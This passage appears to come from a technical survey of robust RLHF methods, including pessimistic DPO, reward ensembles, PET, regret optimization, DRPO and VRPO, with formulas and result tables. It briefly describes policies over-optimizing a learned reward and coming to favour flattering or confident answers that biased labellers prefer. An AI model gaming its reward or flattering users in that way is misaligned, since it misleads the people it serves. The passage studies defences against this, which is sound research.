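The allowance depends on how well the comparisons connect a response to the others. Ahmed and colleagues treat responses as points of a graph and comparisons as links, and derive κ from the graph's Laplacian matrix. If labellers compare A with B 100 times and B with C four times, the allowance for C is about 1.9 times that for A. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the true rewards lie within the allowances with high probability if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with those rewards.

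A biased labeller violates that assumption. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons shrinks every allowance tenfold, even if the labels are wrong. In online training, this weakens the protection where developers need it most. The flattering answer in the earlier example is rare at first, so its allowance is large. Once the policy starts to favour it, training collects many more comparisons involving it, all with the same bias, and the allowance shrinks.

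The experiments are small. In a grid world with safe and risky actions, pessimistic DPO earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and violated constraints 73% less often. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, reweighting left preference accuracy at 0.58, and the 95% confidence interval included chance. Reweighting also widened the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses from 21.97 to at most 23.05, which is not evidence of greater robustness.

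Other methods train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common ways of combining the scores from one formula. An adversary may change the distribution of a response's reward but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so, which leaves an effective reward of

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

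This approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If eight of ten models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, the value rises from near −1 when β is small toward the average of 0.6 when β is large.

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
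| Exact formula | 0.18 | −0.84 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | 0.24 | −2.96 |
| Lowest score | −1 | −1 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a score far below that of any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues point out that the rule can go too low in this way, but still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the exact formula well. For simplicity, they use the same β for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty, though the two can differ. If all ten models were trained on the same biased labels, they may all give the same wrong score, and every rule in the table would then give that score too.

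### The objection that pessimism excludes good policies

A policy that differs greatly from the training data may be good or bad. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that too much pessimism rules out the good ones, and that a KL penalty is a crude form of pessimism. Their method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), makes the reward model pessimistic and then drops the KL penalty.

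PET trains the reward model to predict the labels in the dataset while giving a low score to the policy that best exploits it. The score is relative to a reference policy, so adding a constant to every reward does not change it. The exploiting policy is *rejection sampling*, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Choosing the response with a different reward model cannot raise the average score under the model being trained, so PET does not have to train an opposing policy.

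On a dataset of Reddit summaries, PET raised the win rate of rejection sampling against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy trained on the pessimistic reward without any penalty moved far from the data and still performed well, which supports the claim that distance from the data is a poor guide to quality. However, because the reward model must still predict the labels, it cannot lower the reward for a response that biased labellers consistently prefer.

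### Distributionally robust regret optimization

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the adversary but give it a different target. Users may value a response differently, so they put a Wasserstein ball around a distribution of reward functions. A policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward of each response, which reduces the ball to a simple set. For each prompt, the average rewards s may differ from the learned rewards r̂ by a total of at most δ:

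$$\sum_i |s_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta.$$

To cause the most regret, the adversary raises the reward of a single response i by δ. The best policy would then always give that response and earn r̂ᵢ + δ. The actual policy gives it with probability πᵢ, so it gains only δπᵢ. Lowering the rewards of other responses cannot do more damage. The worst-case regret is therefore

$$\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

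An adversary that targets reward instead lowers the reward of the most probable response, which costs the policy δ times the largest πᵢ. This cost is the same whichever response is most probable, so the policy protects itself by dividing its probability equally among the highest-scoring responses. Minimizing regret gives more probability to responses with higher scores. Wang and colleagues call the solution water-filling: each response below the top one gets the amount by which its reward exceeds a common threshold, divided by δ, and the top response gets what remains. With learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the two methods choose these policies:

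| Budget δ | Minimizing worst-case regret | Maximizing worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 1 | 60% / 40% / 0% | 50% / 50% / 0% |
| 2 | 53% / 43% / 3% | 33% / 33% / 33% |

At δ = 2, the policy with the highest worst-case reward gives the response with a score of 0 as often as the other two.

Wang and colleagues prove that minimizing regret earns at least as much true reward as maximizing worst-case reward whenever the true rewards rank the responses in the same order as the learned ones. Under that condition, however, developers need neither method, because always giving the top-ranked response earns the most true reward. When the learned ranking is wrong, minimizing regret can earn less. For example, if the true reward of the top-ranked response is −1, which a budget of 2 allows, the regret-minimizing policy earns −0.19 on average and the policy that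 divides its probability equally earns −0.07.

#### From the formula to training

Searching all possible responses for the maximum in the formula is infeasible, so the algorithm estimates a smooth version of it from a sampled group. In practice, this adds a bonus to the reward of each sampled response, which is largest for responses that score well but have a low probability under the policy. Pessimistic methods instead reduce uncertain rewards. The rest of the training procedure is GRPO without a KL penalty. The budget grows with the KL divergence from the initial policy, since the reward model is probably less reliable on unfamiliar responses.

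The experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct against a small reward model and evaluated it with a larger "gold" reward model. The table shows each method's highest gold score, measured as the improvement over the initial policy and averaged over five seeds. PPO is the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

| Method | Peak gold score | Training reward at that point | KL from initial policy |
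|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, smooth bonus, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus for one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Both regret methods clearly beat worst-case reward, which did worse than ordinary training. This is good evidence that worst-case reward can be too conservative. The evidence that regret improves on ordinary training is weaker, because the simpler regret method finished below both GRPO and PPO. The other regret method beat GRPO by 0.16, but it needed the smooth bonus and a growing budget, with settings chosen from a grid. Finding the peak also requires the gold model, which developers would not have.

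The benefit depends on the quality of the training reward. In the main experiment, the small reward model agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of comparisons. With a reward model that agreed on 95.2%, all the methods performed similarly. With one that agreed on 73.6%, over-optimization was more severe and the methods differed more. For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned the small model on 20,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, which is the ideal oracle in this setup, so the errors came from what the small model had failed to learn. The run at 73.6% used the reward model without this fine-tuning, so it is closer to a test of a wrong labeller.

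### Correcting the estimate without an adversary

Some methods called robust assume no adversary. They aim to estimate the labeller's preferences accurately even when part of the statistical model is wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often a policy's response would beat one from the reference policy. One way is to fit a preference model ĝ and use its predictions. Another is to reweight the observed labels by w = π/π_ref, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a response. Their method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), starts from the model's predicted win rate and adds the average of

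$$\tfrac12\,(w_1-w_2)\,(Z-\hat g),$$

where Z is 1 if the labeller picked the first response and 0 otherwise. If the preference model is right, Z − ĝ averages to zero, and wrong weights do no harm. If the weights are right, this term exactly cancels the preference model's error.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equally often, the labeller prefers A to B with probability 0.70, and the new policy always gives A. The new policy's win rate against the reference policy is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60, counting identical responses as a tie. A wrong preference model predicts 0.50 for A against B, and a wrong estimate of the reference policy puts the frequency of A at 80%.

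| Preference model | Estimate of reference policy | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.600 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.600 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.600 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5625 |

When the preference model and the weight are both wrong, the error is 0.0375, which is the preference model's error in the win rate (0.10) times the relative error in the weight (0.375). The bound on the trained policy's shortfall contains a similar product, plus terms for the sample size and the KL penalty. In the corresponding bounds for PPO and DPO, an error in the reward or the reference policy is not multiplied by a second error.

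The method needs moderate weights, and the implementation clips large ones. If a policy always gives a response that has a reference probability of 0.01, that response has a weight of 100. In tests on the Reddit summaries, where the estimate of the reference policy was wrong, DRPO's summaries beat those of Dr. DPO in 72.5% of GPT-4o's comparisons and those of the debiased loss in 65.0%. After training on HH-RLHF, DRPO performed about as well as those two methods on AlpacaEval.

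In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) accept that the main preference model is wrong and reduce the variance of the fit. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), first trains a richer auxiliary model. It then subtracts the loss that the auxiliary model predicts on the labelled pairs and adds the loss it predicts on fresh pairs from the reference policy. If the reference policy is known, these terms cancel on average, so the expected loss stays the same.

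A cycle of preferences illustrates the benefit. Suppose the labeller prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.70. With equal numbers of each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward. If a sample contains 40 comparisons of A with B and 30 of each of the other two pairs, the fit tends to give A a higher reward than B. The fresh pairs, which need no labels, largely remove the effect of this chance imbalance. When the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the same rewards fit every pair, so the mix of pairs matters little and the method brings no gain in large samples.

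On HH-RLHF, GPT judged VRPO's responses better than DPO's 78–81% of the time and better than Dr. DPO's 53–64%, depending on the sampling temperature. VRPO used a hinge loss, but DPO with a hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO, so the choice of loss probably does not explain the gain. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the word "robust" suggests, because with unlimited data VRPO reaches the same parameters as the method it modifies. In the counterexample of Gopalan and colleagues, where a one-parameter policy ends up worse than the reference, VRPO would approach the same bad policy with less noise.

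### A wrong model and a biased labeller

The assumptions about labels show which faults each method can handle.

| Method | Assumption about labels or rewards | Does it cover a bias that all labellers share? |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic DPO (Ahmed and colleagues) | Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards | No |
| PET | Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards | No |
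| Worst-case regret (Wang and colleagues) | True average rewards lie within δ of the learned ones | Yes, if δ is large enough |
| DRPO | Labels come from the preferences that the policy should satisfy | No |
| VRPO | Labels come from those preferences, and the reference policy is known | No |

A preference model is wrong if it cannot describe the labels, even when they express exactly the preferences developers want to teach. For example, the Bradley–Terry model cannot describe cyclic preferences, but it may perfectly fit the labels of a biased labeller. Developers can detect a wrong model from the labels because its predictions fail on some pairs, but they cannot detect a labeller's bias from the labels alone.

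Suppose the ideal probability of preferring response A is 0.45, but the labeller likes A's confident tone and picks it with probability 0.70. A policy that always gives A has an ideal win rate of 0.475, so it is worse than the reference. DRPO estimates the win rate as 0.600, even with the right preference model and reference policy, because the term Z − ĝ compares the model with the labeller, and here the two agree.

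A more flexible preference model can even reproduce the labellers' bias more accurately. If labellers favour long answers only on medical questions, a simple reward model may miss the pattern that a more flexible one learns.

Developers can combine an accurate estimate of the labeller's preferences with an allowance for the labeller's errors. If no preference probability is off by more than ρ, the ideal win rate against the reference policy is lower than the estimate by at most ρ times the share of comparisons in which the two responses differ. In the example, a radius of 0.25 gives a lower limit of 0.600 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.475, which equals the ideal value. The reference policy's win rate against itself is 0.5 under any labeller, so developers who trust that radius would keep the reference policy. With a radius of 0.075, the lower limit is 0.5625, and they would always give A. Maximising the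 worst-case win rate therefore leaves the reference policy unchanged when the preference is within ρ of one half, as the sensitivity penalty does under fixed sampling. Beyond that point, it leads to a policy that always gives the preferred response, because nothing in the objective rewards a moderate policy.
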